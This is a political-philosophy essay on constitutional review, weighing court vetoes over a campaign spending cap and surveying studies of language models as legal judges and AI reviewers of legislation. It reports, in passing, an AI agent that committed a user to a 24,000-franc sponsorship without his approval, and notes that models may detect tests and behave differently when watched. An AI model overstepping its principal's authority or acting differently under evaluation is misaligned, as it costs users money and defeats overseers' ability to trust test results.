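In Hickey's reading, Pettit wants institutions to give citizens equal shares in popular control, which works slowly. People who regard each other as equals tend to argue from reasons that they expect others to accept as relevant. Over time, some of these reasons become shared norms, which make certain policies almost unthinkable without dictating any particular law. The norms can change, and some may be unjust. The people force a government to act on acceptable terms mainly through these norms, and judges do not stand above the process.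 Hickey thinks Bellamy was mistaken to read Pettit as believing in objective common interests that judges could enforce, though he grants that an early essay by Pettit gives some grounds for that reading.

Shared norms can settle the dispute over one of the two spending caps but not the other. A court that strikes down the 10,000-dollar cap because it shuts out challengers relies on a norm that almost everyone shares, since incumbents could hardly expect challengers to accept "this rule keeps us in our seats" as a reason. In the dispute over the 200,000-dollar cap, nearly everyone accepts both free speech and an equal political voice as norms, so the judges have to choose between them.

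Kyritsis's warning to Harel that judges can also dominate people applies here too. If judges strike down the 200,000-dollar cap, its supporters are subject to officials they cannot remove. The candidate could contest the legislature's decision, but the cap's supporters have no comparable way to contest the court's. Bellamy uses Pettit's own ideal of freedom to argue against constitutional review.

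Judges may have less freedom than this suggests. Lever points out that they publish their reasons, which later litigants can use against them, and must explain any departure from precedent. They also rely on others to carry out their rulings. She cites the legal scholar Barry Friedman's comparison of public opinion to a bungee cord, which lets a court move some distance before pulling it back. But judges offer little protection against a majority if public opinion constrains them tightly, and the worry about domination returns if the constraint is loose. These limits also do not give every citizen an equal share of control over the court.

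Weak review would meet Kyritsis's worry more directly. A candidate could still challenge the cap in public and press the government to defend it, but the judges could not impose their own answer. Pettit's argument therefore supports giving citizens a hearing more clearly than it supports giving a court a veto. A defender of strong review can reply that a government may ignore the challenge, but the defender then has to show that this danger is worse than being subject to judges.

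### Suing the government like anyone else

Annabelle Lever is a political philosopher, and her own case for constitutional review depends on neither the wisdom of judges nor a special theory of freedom. It can be put like this:

1. In a democracy, people can go to court to vindicate their rights against one another.
2. Government officials have no personal claim to special immunity.
3. Therefore, it is desirable that people can vindicate their rights against the legislature in court too.

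Lever agrees with Waldron that nobody has shown whether courts or legislatures protect rights better. She thinks judicial review can be justified without such proof, just as adults may vote without proving that they are wise. She sees much of the value of judicial review as symbolic, because it expresses citizens' authority over those who govern them. She regards it as an attractive addition to democracy, but not a necessary one.

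Lever also defends the people who bring the cases. Waldron suspects that they tend to turn to the courts because they want their opinions to count for more than they would in elections. Lever finds this ungenerous, because legislators have limited time and some injustices never become a political priority, however badly they affect particular people. Until 1973, British mothers had no legal right to consent to surgery for their children or to apply for their passports. The government changed the law after Joan Vickers, a member of Parliament, drew attention to the problem with a bill of her own. Parliament had dealt with a depression and a world war in the preceding half-century, but Lever asks which democratic principle required women to wait for it to act.

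Her comparison with private lawsuits is weaker than it looks. If your neighbour breaks your fence, the court applies a law that the legislature can change, and its order binds only the two of you. A court that refuses to apply the spending cap changes the rules for every candidate and voter, including millions who supported the cap and took no part in the case. Citizens can also sue the government even where courts cannot review statutes. Waldron accepts that courts may require ministers and other officials to obey the law, and objects only when judges overrule the legislature.

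The guardianship example also differs from the spending cap because, by Lever's account, Parliament had other priorities and left the injustice uncorrected. A declaration of incompatibility can bring such an injustice to legislators' attention. Lever thinks this is inadequate because ministers need not act, and she has a point. But her example does not show why a court should be able to overrule legislators who have just debated a question and voted 300 to 200.

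### Why a veto is not neutral

All four arguments are easier to accept because a court has only a limited part in government. Judges can stop a spending cap, but they cannot introduce one or choose its size. Even this limited power is not neutral, because a power to stop changes in the law favours the people who want no change. May's theorem, which Waldron cites in defence of majority voting, helps to show why.

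The theorem singles out majority rule partly because majority rule treats the two options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. Suppose each side has the same number of voters. If a rule also treats voters alike, its result depends only on the numbers on each side, which would stay the same if everyone switched, so the result would stay the same too. But the switch must also reverse the result, and only a tie is the same when reversed, so equal numbers must produce a tie. One extra vote for either option breaks the tie in its favour, and further votes keep it ahead, so the option with more votes always wins.

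A court's veto produces a different pattern:

| | Most judges accept a cap | Most judges reject a cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Most legislators want a cap** | Cap | No cap |
| **Most legislators want no cap** | No cap | No cap |

A cap needs to win in both institutions, so its opponents need to win in only one. In the example, the legislators voted for the cap by 300 to 200, the judges rejected it by five to four, and the country had no cap. If all 509 changed their minds, the judges would accept a cap by five to four, but the legislators would reject it by 300 to 200. The country would still have no cap even though everyone had switched sides, which violates the condition that a rule treat both options alike. The veto also treats voters differently, because five judges can block a cap, while it would take 250 legislators to do the same.

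Here the veto favours the existing law, which sets no limit on spending. If the country already had a cap and a new majority repealed it, a court that annulled the repeal would be favouring the cap. But a challenge to a cap is more likely to reach a court than a challenge to its repeal, because the constitution protects speech and has no provision on campaign money. An opponent of a cap can challenge the statute under the speech clause, while a citizen who thinks that unlimited spending denies her an equal political voice may have no statute to challenge and no clause to cite. Waldron notices a similar problem with bills of rights that protect property but not welfare. Judges may give property more weight than they would if both were listed, and strike down statutes meant to make up for the omission. When a court strikes down a statute that has been in force for decades, it changes the existing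 law, and the bias is then towards whatever the law would be without the statute.

Bellamy has come to worry that constitutional review protects the status quo and vested interests in the name of individual rights. Hickey takes this seriously but thinks the problem is especially acute in the United States, partly because its constitution is hard to amend. How strongly review favors the status quo depends on how legislators can respond. After five judges reject the cap, its supporters need 334 of the 500 votes if they can restore it only by a two-thirds amendment, and 251 if they have a Canadian-style override. They need no further vote if the court can only issue a declaration.

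A rule that is not neutral may still be justified. Waldron himself points out that in most legislatures a bill has to pass two houses, which gives opponents of change the same kind of advantage. He treats this as an adjustment that democracies make to get better outcomes. A defender of constitutional review can say the same about a court, but then has to concede that review departs from equal treatment and argue that the benefits justify it. The comparison is also imperfect, because members of a second house usually have to win elections.

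The case for accepting this departure is strongest when legislators threaten political equality. Zurn's *Deliberative Democracy and Constitutional Review* examines the theory of the American legal scholar John Hart Ely, who thought that courts should act as referees of the democratic process. They should look hardest at laws that election winners use to keep their rivals out of power, and at laws that deny minorities what the majority has provided for itself. On this view, judges who strike down the 10,000-dollar cap protect citizens' equal say from the legislators. But referees need to know what counts as a fair contest, and people disagree about that in the case of the 200,000-dollar cap, so five judges who strike it down adopt one side's view of a fair election.

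Shared authority does answer the charge that constitutional review amounts to rule by judges. Five judges who can block a cap but cannot introduce one do not govern the country, and a veto over some laws does not place them above the legislature in general. But a citizen who supported the cap can accept this and still ask why her opponents needed to win only once. The partnership between courts and legislatures does not explain that advantage. A defender has to justify it with a further reason that applies to the law in question, such as the legislators' interest in their own seats or a minority's weakness at the polls. Such a reason is hard to find for the 200,000-dollar cap, and a court that could only ask the legislators to reconsider would treat the two sides more equally.

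## How well can AI systems do a constitutional reviewer's work?

A body that can only ask legislators to reconsider a statute could be an AI reviewer instead of a court. An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks whether legislation conforms to constitutional rights and whose findings have some official effect. To review the spending cap, it would have to find the relevant law, apply it consistently, weigh both sides' arguments, and reach a defensible view on a question that the free-speech clause does not settle.

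Researchers have mostly tested these abilities one at a time, and more often on ordinary lawsuits than on the validity of statutes. They have mainly tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers have released stronger models than any in the studies below, so a failure by a 2024 model is weak evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026.

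### Following precedent in a war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model a case that 31 US federal judges had decided under nearly the same conditions in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case was a simulated appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The judges had to decide whether prosecutors needed to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

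Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that pointed to reversal. They also varied the defendant's character, although legally only the precedent should have mattered. He either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. It differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time in that version, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. Across all four versions, the defendant's character had no significant effect on the model's decisions, but it did affect the judges' decisions, although none mentioned it in their reasons.

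GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but not consistently. It upheld the conviction in 98 per cent of runs when the precedent supported it, and in about 76 per cent when the precedent pointed to reversal. The judges upheld it about 65 per cent of the time when the precedent supported it and about 86 per cent when the precedent pointed to reversal. This is the opposite of what following precedent would produce, but it may be an accident of the small sample. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding lower courts. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

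GPT-4o's decisions were closer to those of 91 law students who took part in a later version of the experiment. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is probably a worse judge than the professionals, since few people would want students as judges. I am not sure this follows.

When Posner and Saran repeated the test with newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 12 of the 14 reruns also produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Students might apply a precedent more faithfully than judges in a short exercise but still lack other things a judge needs.

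### A road accident, and what counts as an error

Because a war crimes appeal is not a typical case, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a more ordinary one in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment in which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 US federal judges which state's law governed a car accident. A woman had been badly injured while her friend was driving. Nebraska law would give her 750,000 dollars for pain, disfigurement and similar harms, but Kansas law limited such damages to 250,000 dollars.

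Klerman and Spamann asked some judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident. They asked others to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived at the time. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times, 25 for each of eight versions, and then tried other models.

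| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' low score of 52 per cent combines two quite different results. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer. Under South Dakota's looser standard, only 22 of 48 did, and Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 were all wrong. The standard lists several factors, and a judge could reasonably give more weight to where the injury happened. Judges also chose Nebraska law more often than the experimenters' reading required, perhaps because they thought it unjust to limit the damages of someone so badly hurt, but the sample is too small to be sure.

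GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it can apply a clear rule without error, but under the looser standard the score shows only that the model agreed with the experimenters every time. A reviewer of the spending cap would also be applying a loose standard, since "freedom of speech" is at least as open to interpretation as "most significant relationship". The experiment also left out the constitutional question its facts raised. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit on damages because it violated the right to a jury trial, but the materials used the earlier law, and neither the judges nor the models had to decide whether the limit was valid.

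A reviewer also has to explain its findings. Posner and Saran read GPT-5's short opinions and found them clear and accurate in every case. GPT-4o had made more mistakes, most often by looking at where the two people lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident, which was also the judges' most common mistake. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), examiners in Poland were much less impressed with the models they marked on the qualifying exam for the country's National Appeal Chamber. They warned that one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." The models' factual correctness averaged 72 per cent, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40 per cent of the time.

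### The same question in other words

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reached a less favourable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025), Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different wordings, and its answers changed with the wording. Choi also found that different models disagreed substantially.

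Suppose a model rejects a $200,000 spending cap under 1,100 wordings of the same question and accepts it under 900. That 55-to-45 split is almost the same as a five-to-four vote among judges, but the judges disagree because they have different views of free speech, which their opinions explain. The model's split comes from changes in wording that should make no difference, so whoever writes the question may decide the result without knowing it.

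A model's answer to a legal question can change even when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win on 500 hard questions from real cases. With the setting that controls randomness at zero, the models still sometimes gave inconsistent answers, and some did so on up to half of the questions.

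These results are compatible with GPT-5's perfect score. Posner and Saran used a newer model, supplied all the legal materials, and chose a problem with an expected answer. GPT-5 also followed the law every time when they changed the instructions to say it was part of an experiment, but one change is a much easier test than 2,000. Testing whether the newest models are reliable enough for constitutional review would require giving a current model full legal materials on a disputed rights question and varying the wording many times.

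Running a model repeatedly and taking the majority answer would make its findings steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. Condorcet's theorem, under which a majority of nine judges is more reliable than one, assumes that the judges decide independently. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs are more like asking one person again and again. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota run but wrong in every Wyoming run. Taking the majority of more runs would not have corrected the Wyoming answer.

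Kieffaber thinks reviewers should instead use a classifier, a kind of AI that sorts cases into categories. He reports that Arbitrus, a classifier he helped to build, gave perfectly consistent answers in a smaller version of Choi's test. He also argues that the highest purpose of a judge is consistency that people can amend. Consistency matters because legislators drafting a spending cap need to know what a reviewer will accept. But it isn't enough, because a system that rejected every cap, including one of ten million dollars, would also be perfectly consistent.

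### Tests closer to constitutional review

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) used 28 decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to test whether models can recognise how judges argue. German lawyers traditionally sort arguments about a law's meaning into four kinds, based on its wording, its place among other provisions, its history and its purpose. The models had to identify sentences that made each kind of argument, along with some simpler features of the court's reasoning.

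Ringe reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If 50 sentences argue from wording and a model picks out 50, 40 of them correctly, it scores 80. Average scores for the four models ranged from 70.4 to 79.2. The models did best on arguments from wording, averaging 82.9, and worst on arguments from a law's place among other provisions, averaging 58.4. They often relied on superficial clues, such as the German word for "wording" or a reference to another section.

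The four models were two versions of DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and MiniMax M3. Ringe did not test the most capable closed models, and one doctoral student in law supplied all the correct answers. The test also covers only one part of the court's work, settling what a statute means. Sentences that merely assess whether a statute is compatible with the constitution do not count as readings of it. A high score would show that a model can follow an argument about what a spending statute means, but not that it can judge whether the statute is constitutional.

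*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on 30 recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model receives the facts and the alleged violations, and has to reason about how the court would rule. These cases are close in subject to the spending cap, but forecasting a ruling is a different task from reviewing a law. A good forecast would help government lawyers who want to know whether judges will accept a 100,000-dollar cap, but it would not show whether the judges were right, because a model that copied the court perfectly would also copy its mistakes.

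AI systems may also have difficulty forecasting judges' votes. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how 25 federal judges would vote in the war crimes appeal, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case, regardless of the precedent or the defendant.

A reviewer has to listen to both sides without simply agreeing with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests this with 15 cases that had divided appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models act as advocates and write arguments of varying quality for each side, while others act as judges. The facts and the law stay the same, so if a judge model changes its decision when a better advocate takes over one side, the quality of advocacy has affected the result.

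Arguments should sometimes change a reviewer's view, because a judge whom no argument could move would not be giving anyone a hearing. Suttle and Lillis cite earlier research, not on legal questions, in which larger models and models that reason step by step were harder to persuade. How easily a reviewer is persuaded matters especially for the spending cap, because if it usually sided with the more skilful advocate, candidates who could afford the best lawyers would have an advantage in the dispute over whether money should count for so much in elections.

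### Where the interpretive choice goes

Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that an AI reviewer cannot replace the personal views of five judges with a neutral reading of the constitution, though the hope that it might is one of its attractions. They think language models could make constitutional analysis better and more efficient, but found that the answers depended heavily on how people framed the question and which counterarguments they raised. Using a model therefore shifts the interpretive choice to the people who question it.

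Suppose two models give different interpretations of the word "soldier" in the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. An official who consults one model and adopts its interpretation has in effect chosen between the two by choosing the model. She could consult both, but she would then need a reason to prefer one answer, and that reason would have to come from a view about how to interpret the constitution.

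With the spending cap, too, someone would have to decide whether to ask what "freedom of speech" meant to the people who adopted the clause or what it should mean now, and whether to mention equal political voice in the question. Reasonable people disagree about these choices, and a model's answer does not settle the disagreement. The company that trained the model has also made choices that the official may not know about. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models are unreliable arbiters of language because private interests shape them.

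Posner and Saran's experiments complicate the point about framing by suggesting that the person who frames the question may influence the answer without being able to control it. They told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal according to each of several judicial philosophies, including legal realism, which lets judges depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons. The choice of philosophy ought to matter, but in the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent supporting conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and changed only its explanation. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, however, it disagreed with the court much more often in cases where precedent pointed to reversal.

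*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model may settle on one contested meaning and present it as if it were a fact about language, leaving out the rival readings, which can make it hard to see that the model made a choice. A divided court usually does better, because dissenting judges can publish their view. An AI reviewer could be required to set out the best case for each side, but it would first have to recognise that the text has more than one plausible reading. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, found that GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with a US appeals court in four of eight cases about whether a legal text was ambiguous. This was a small test of an old model, and it would be easy to repeat with a current one.

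### What officials already use AI for

Judges and governments are already using AI, although these questions remain unsettled. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* recounts how the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". He treated the answers as one piece of evidence about ordinary usage, and the judges decided the cases.

Some courts that review legislation use AI to manage their work. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a tool called MARIA in December 2024 to help draft case summaries and reports, which remain subject to review by the court's staff and judges. Colombia's Constitutional Court has developed a system called PretorIA to sort the very large number of fundamental-rights cases it receives, while people choose which ones it reviews. In 2024 the Colombian court ruled, in a case where a judge had used ChatGPT, that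 such tools may assist judges but not replace their reasoning.

Other tools search the law itself. Researchers at Stanford University built STARA, which searches a whole legal code for every provision of a particular kind. San Francisco's city attorney used it to find reports that city law required officials to produce, many of them out of date. The office's lawyers checked the results and proposed changes, which needed approval from the elected Board of Supervisors. A reviewer could use a similar tool to find every statute that restricts political spending. Courts generally see only the laws that somebody challenges, so this might be an improvement even if the tool were never used to judge whether the statutes it found were valid.

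Governments have also begun to use AI to write and screen rules. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft legislation and suggest amendments, though the country's authorities would keep the power to enact them. In the United States that year, the cost-cutting team known as DOGE used an AI tool to flag federal regulations it classed as not required by statute. The tool could recommend repealing a regulation, but the responsible agency had to decide whether to repeal it and follow the legal procedure for doing so.

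## Could an AI reviewer be a partner in the sense these accounts require?

The city attorney in San Francisco used AI as a tool, and people decided what to do with the results. A partner in government would need a recognised role of its own. Kyritsis and Kavanagh developed their tests for institutions made up of people, so applying those tests to an AI reviewer goes further than either of them does.

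Suppose the country with the spending cap sets up an AI reviewer. It examines every bill before the final vote and publishes a finding on whether the bill respects constitutional rights. Legislators must answer an adverse finding in public, but they may pass the bill anyway.

### Does its make-up suit it to the task?

Kyritsis thinks courts are suited to checking legislatures mainly because judges are independent and have no seats to defend. An AI reviewer also has no seat to defend, and no party can promise it a promotion. If legislators propose the 10,000-dollar cap to protect themselves, the reviewer gains nothing by overlooking that.

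An AI reviewer could also do things that a court cannot. Courts wait for somebody to sue, and by then an election may have taken place under the cap. The reviewer could use printing and postage prices to work out how many households a challenger could reach in each district, and report before the vote that 10,000 dollars would not pay for one leaflet per household. It could also search old statutes for injustices that nobody has had the money or the votes to challenge. Lever gives the example of British mothers, who did not get equal legal authority over their children until 1973. Such a search might have found that injustice much earlier.

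An AI reviewer fits Kyritsis's account less well in another respect, because he defines a court as a body that judges specific disputes, and a reviewer of bills has no parties before it. Unless the designers add some kind of hearing, people affected by a bill can't point out what the drafters overlooked. Kyritsis's argument also rests mostly on independence, which an AI system may lack even if it has no ambitions of its own, because it may serve someone else's.

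### Who controls the reviewer?

In 1929 Austria had to amend its constitution before the governing side could fill the Constitutional Court with its followers. The owner of an AI reviewer would only have to install a new version. The change would affect every later finding, and the public might not notice.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that companies could direct their AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. Kolt is discussing enforcement, but the same worry applies to an AI that reviews laws. If the company that runs the reviewer also pays for political advertising, it has a stake in how the reviewer judges a cap on political spending, because the cap would limit the company's own spending.

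State ownership has the opposite problem, because if the government of the day chooses the model and writes its instructions, the legislative majority controls the reviewer meant to check it. A separate public body could instead own the reviewer, keep each version in service for a fixed term, and publish every change. This would protect the reviewer roughly as secure tenure protects judges, although someone would still have to decide when a version had become too outdated or faulty to keep.

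Kolt also points out that models have begun to help write the rules that govern them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" to guide their behaviour and lists five employees and several Claude models as its authors. An AI reviewer examining a bill about AI reviewers would similarly be helping to decide the rules that govern it. Human judges also rule on the extent of their own powers, as Waldron complained, but that does not make the problem any smaller.

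### Shared models and shared values

Even if nobody tampers with the reviewer, it may not be independent of whoever writes the bills. Companies build most AI agents on a few base models, which are general-purpose models adapted for particular jobs. Kolt notes that an agent drafting legislation and an agent judging it might use the same base model and would then inherit the same reasoning and values, a danger he calls a "legal monoculture".

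Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, offer some evidence about values. They had six families of models write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played every member of a constitutional assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The assemblies agreed on a common core, such as due process and protection from arbitrary termination. Beyond that, each family had its own emphasis, even though the characters were supposed to disagree. Half of the Z-AI model's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent of GPT-OSS's.

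A constitution for AI agents is only indirect evidence of how a model would assess campaign money, and Ricaud and Galushko did not test how the models judge statutes. But suppose a model that leans towards free expression over political equality both drafts and reviews a bill to abolish all spending limits. Its approval would look like agreement between two institutions, even though the same leaning had produced both the bill and the finding.

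### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, comparing the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, while random guesses among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for a government, which would presumably want the most accurate models for both drafting and reviewing.

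Shared errors matter more when models are often wrong, and models still often err on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones.

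People share mistakes too, and lawyers who attended the same schools and read the same precedents may share a good many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, makes a rough comparison. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

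9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human answers were worth between four and six independent votes. Those people were not judges and the task was not legal, but the comparison suggests that the views of nine judges are more independent of one another than those of nine models.

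### How much does a second check add?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. Applied to bills, it looks like this:

chance that both miss a violation = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of violations each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share both would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the additional share both miss because they tend to make the same mistakes.

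Suppose 1,000 draft bills each contain a serious violation of rights. The drafting model checks its own work and misses the violation in 100 of them. The reviewer also misses 10 per cent overall. If r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the violation in a given bill is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation between errors | Violations both miss | Drafting model's misses that the reviewer catches |
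|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 10 | 90 of 100 |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 33 | 67 of 100 |
| 0.36 (same model family) | 42 | 58 of 100 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100 | 0 of 100 |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for 15 models judging simple claims. They read these judgments from the models' internal activity, but errors in the models' direct answers were about as correlated. Nobody has measured the correlation for constitutional questions. Two agents built on the same base model, the case that worries Kolt, would probably fall between the last two rows.

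Buying the reviewer from a different company therefore helps less than one might expect. In the example, it stops nine more bills out of 1,000. A reviewer from the same family that missed only 5 per cent of violations would do slightly better, with about 29 getting past both checks instead of 33. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that mixing families made little difference to how often two models accepted the same falsehood, and that accuracy mattered more.

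They also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key, which is useful because nobody has one for constitutional rights. The method is to ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both "this cap violates free speech" and "this cap does not violate free speech" has made a mistake, whichever side is right. But two models that consistently make the same mistake will pass this test, and it can't distinguish their agreement from agreement on the truth.

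### Can it respond, respect and commit?

In Kavanagh's account, partners must respond to one another, respect and support one another, and be committed to a joint enterprise. An AI reviewer could probably meet the first requirement. It could read the whole debate on the cap, address the reasons legislators gave, and change its finding if they produced better evidence.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) applies a theory of joint activity that has similar requirements for any teammate, human or artificial. Successful teams have common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and their members can predict and direct one another. The requirement that members can direct one another suits a co-worker better than a constitutional check. If legislators could direct the reviewer to drop its objection to the 10,000-dollar cap, it would be easier to work with but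 useless as a reviewer.

Respect is harder because it has to be mutual. The reviewer could be instructed to accept the 200,000-dollar cap as within the legislature's range of choice, even if it rated another policy higher. But legislators would have little reason to feel they owed it anything in return. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that an artificial agent can follow a cooperative strategy while people grant it weaker claims to reciprocal treatment. A minister who mocks a judge's ruling may wrong the judge, but if she mocks an AI reviewer's finding, she wrongs only the citizens whose rights it concerned, if she wrongs anyone.

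The deepest doubts are about commitment. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) applies Bratman's conditions for shared activity to AI agents to work out who should pay when an agent causes harm. Yao says current systems do not form intentions about what "we" will do and have no normative commitments. They create only a "functional illusion" of cooperation by adjusting to feedback and breaking a user's goal into steps. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The agent was pursuing his goal, but it had never proposed the sponsorship to him, so they had no shared plan to pay for it.

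Strasser (2024) takes a middle position, developed with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that exchanges with language models are not properly social but can be "quasi-social", because the model has features that make some social reactions to it more than metaphorical. This seems a better description of a system that can answer a legislator's objection point by point. It also leaves room for future systems. Bratman explains intentions largely by what they do, such as settling plans and keeping them stable, so an AI agent that did all this reliably might come close to having them.

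An AI reviewer would still differ from the partners he describes. He limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, but a reviewer's owner can rewrite it. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists as one of his conditions that each party's intention must depend on the other keeping theirs, but whether the reviewer continues its work depends on whoever pays to run it.

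On Kavanagh's account, the reviewer's attitude to the rules matters even if it behaves well, although a citizen who wants protection from an unfair election law cares about the finding, not the reviewer's intentions. Kavanagh follows Hart in holding that a constitution depends on officials who accept its rules as standards for their own conduct. Kolt calls this the internal point of view. He thinks it is hard to make AI agents comply with the law, and harder to make them regard themselves as bound by it. Tests may not show whether a model accepts the law or only complies with it, because models can often detect when they are being tested and may then act differently.

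So commitment is useful in practice because it gives people grounds to expect good conduct in situations nobody has tested. Suppose a government orders the reviewer's operators to remove its objection to the 10,000-dollar cap. A committed judge who was ordered to drop the same objection could refuse and tell the public why. Even if the reviewer had a flawless record up to that day, the record would be very little evidence of how the version its operators installed the next morning would behave.

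An AI reviewer fits a stricter idea of commitment even less well. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a reply to Bratman, describes imaginary creatures of the kind suggested by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. None of them can drop a joint commitment alone, and one that fails to act on it may face demands and rebukes from the rest. The creatures have an owner, who determines what they commit themselves to. An AI reviewer would also have an owner, and its commitments would be hard to tell apart from the owner's. Legislators could rebuke it, but the rebuke would have a lasting effect only if somebody changed the system.

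The office that runs the model may be a better candidate for partner than the model itself. When the partner is a legislature, Kavanagh's marks already have to apply to individual officials. The officials in a review office could examine the model's findings, decide which to publish, explain them to legislators and resign if a minister interfered. They could also owe and receive comity. The AI system would then support one partner's work, much as research staff now support a court's.

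### Kieffaber's republic

An office staffed by people brings back the human discretion that some supporters of AI judges hope to remove. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a republic, founded in 2030, that removes it completely. Human legislators write the laws, and a state-sponsored model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can ask Judge.AI whether something she wants to do is legal. The answer is binding, so if she does it and is prosecuted, Judge.AI will rule the same way. The republic has no case law, judges or lawyers.

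Kieffaber tells readers to assume that the machine works. He criticizes textualism, the view that judges should follow the written words of the law. He argues that textualists ultimately want only predictability, so an honest textualist must call this republic a utopia.

His republic revives the simple division in which legislatures make law and courts apply it. That division works well when a candidate asks whether she may spend 15,000 dollars under a 10,000-dollar cap. But suppose the republic has a free-speech clause, and she asks whether the cap violates it. Judge.AI "interprets words with perfect mathematical accuracy", but the clause does not specify how much spending a legislature may forbid. The most accurate answer would be that the clause leaves the matter open. If Judge.AI gives a definite ruling instead, it adds something that the clause did not contain, and the ruling has the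 full force of law. Kelsen would say that it had made law as well as applied it. Somebody or something would still have chosen that ruling, even if everyone could predict it perfectly.

Kieffaber also thinks an AI regime could do without the separation of powers, because it exists to mitigate human limitations. But his republic keeps human legislators, who could write election rules to protect their own seats. On Kyritsis's account, they would need a check as much as ever. If Judge.AI only applies statutes, it will enforce the 10,000-dollar cap against every challenger.

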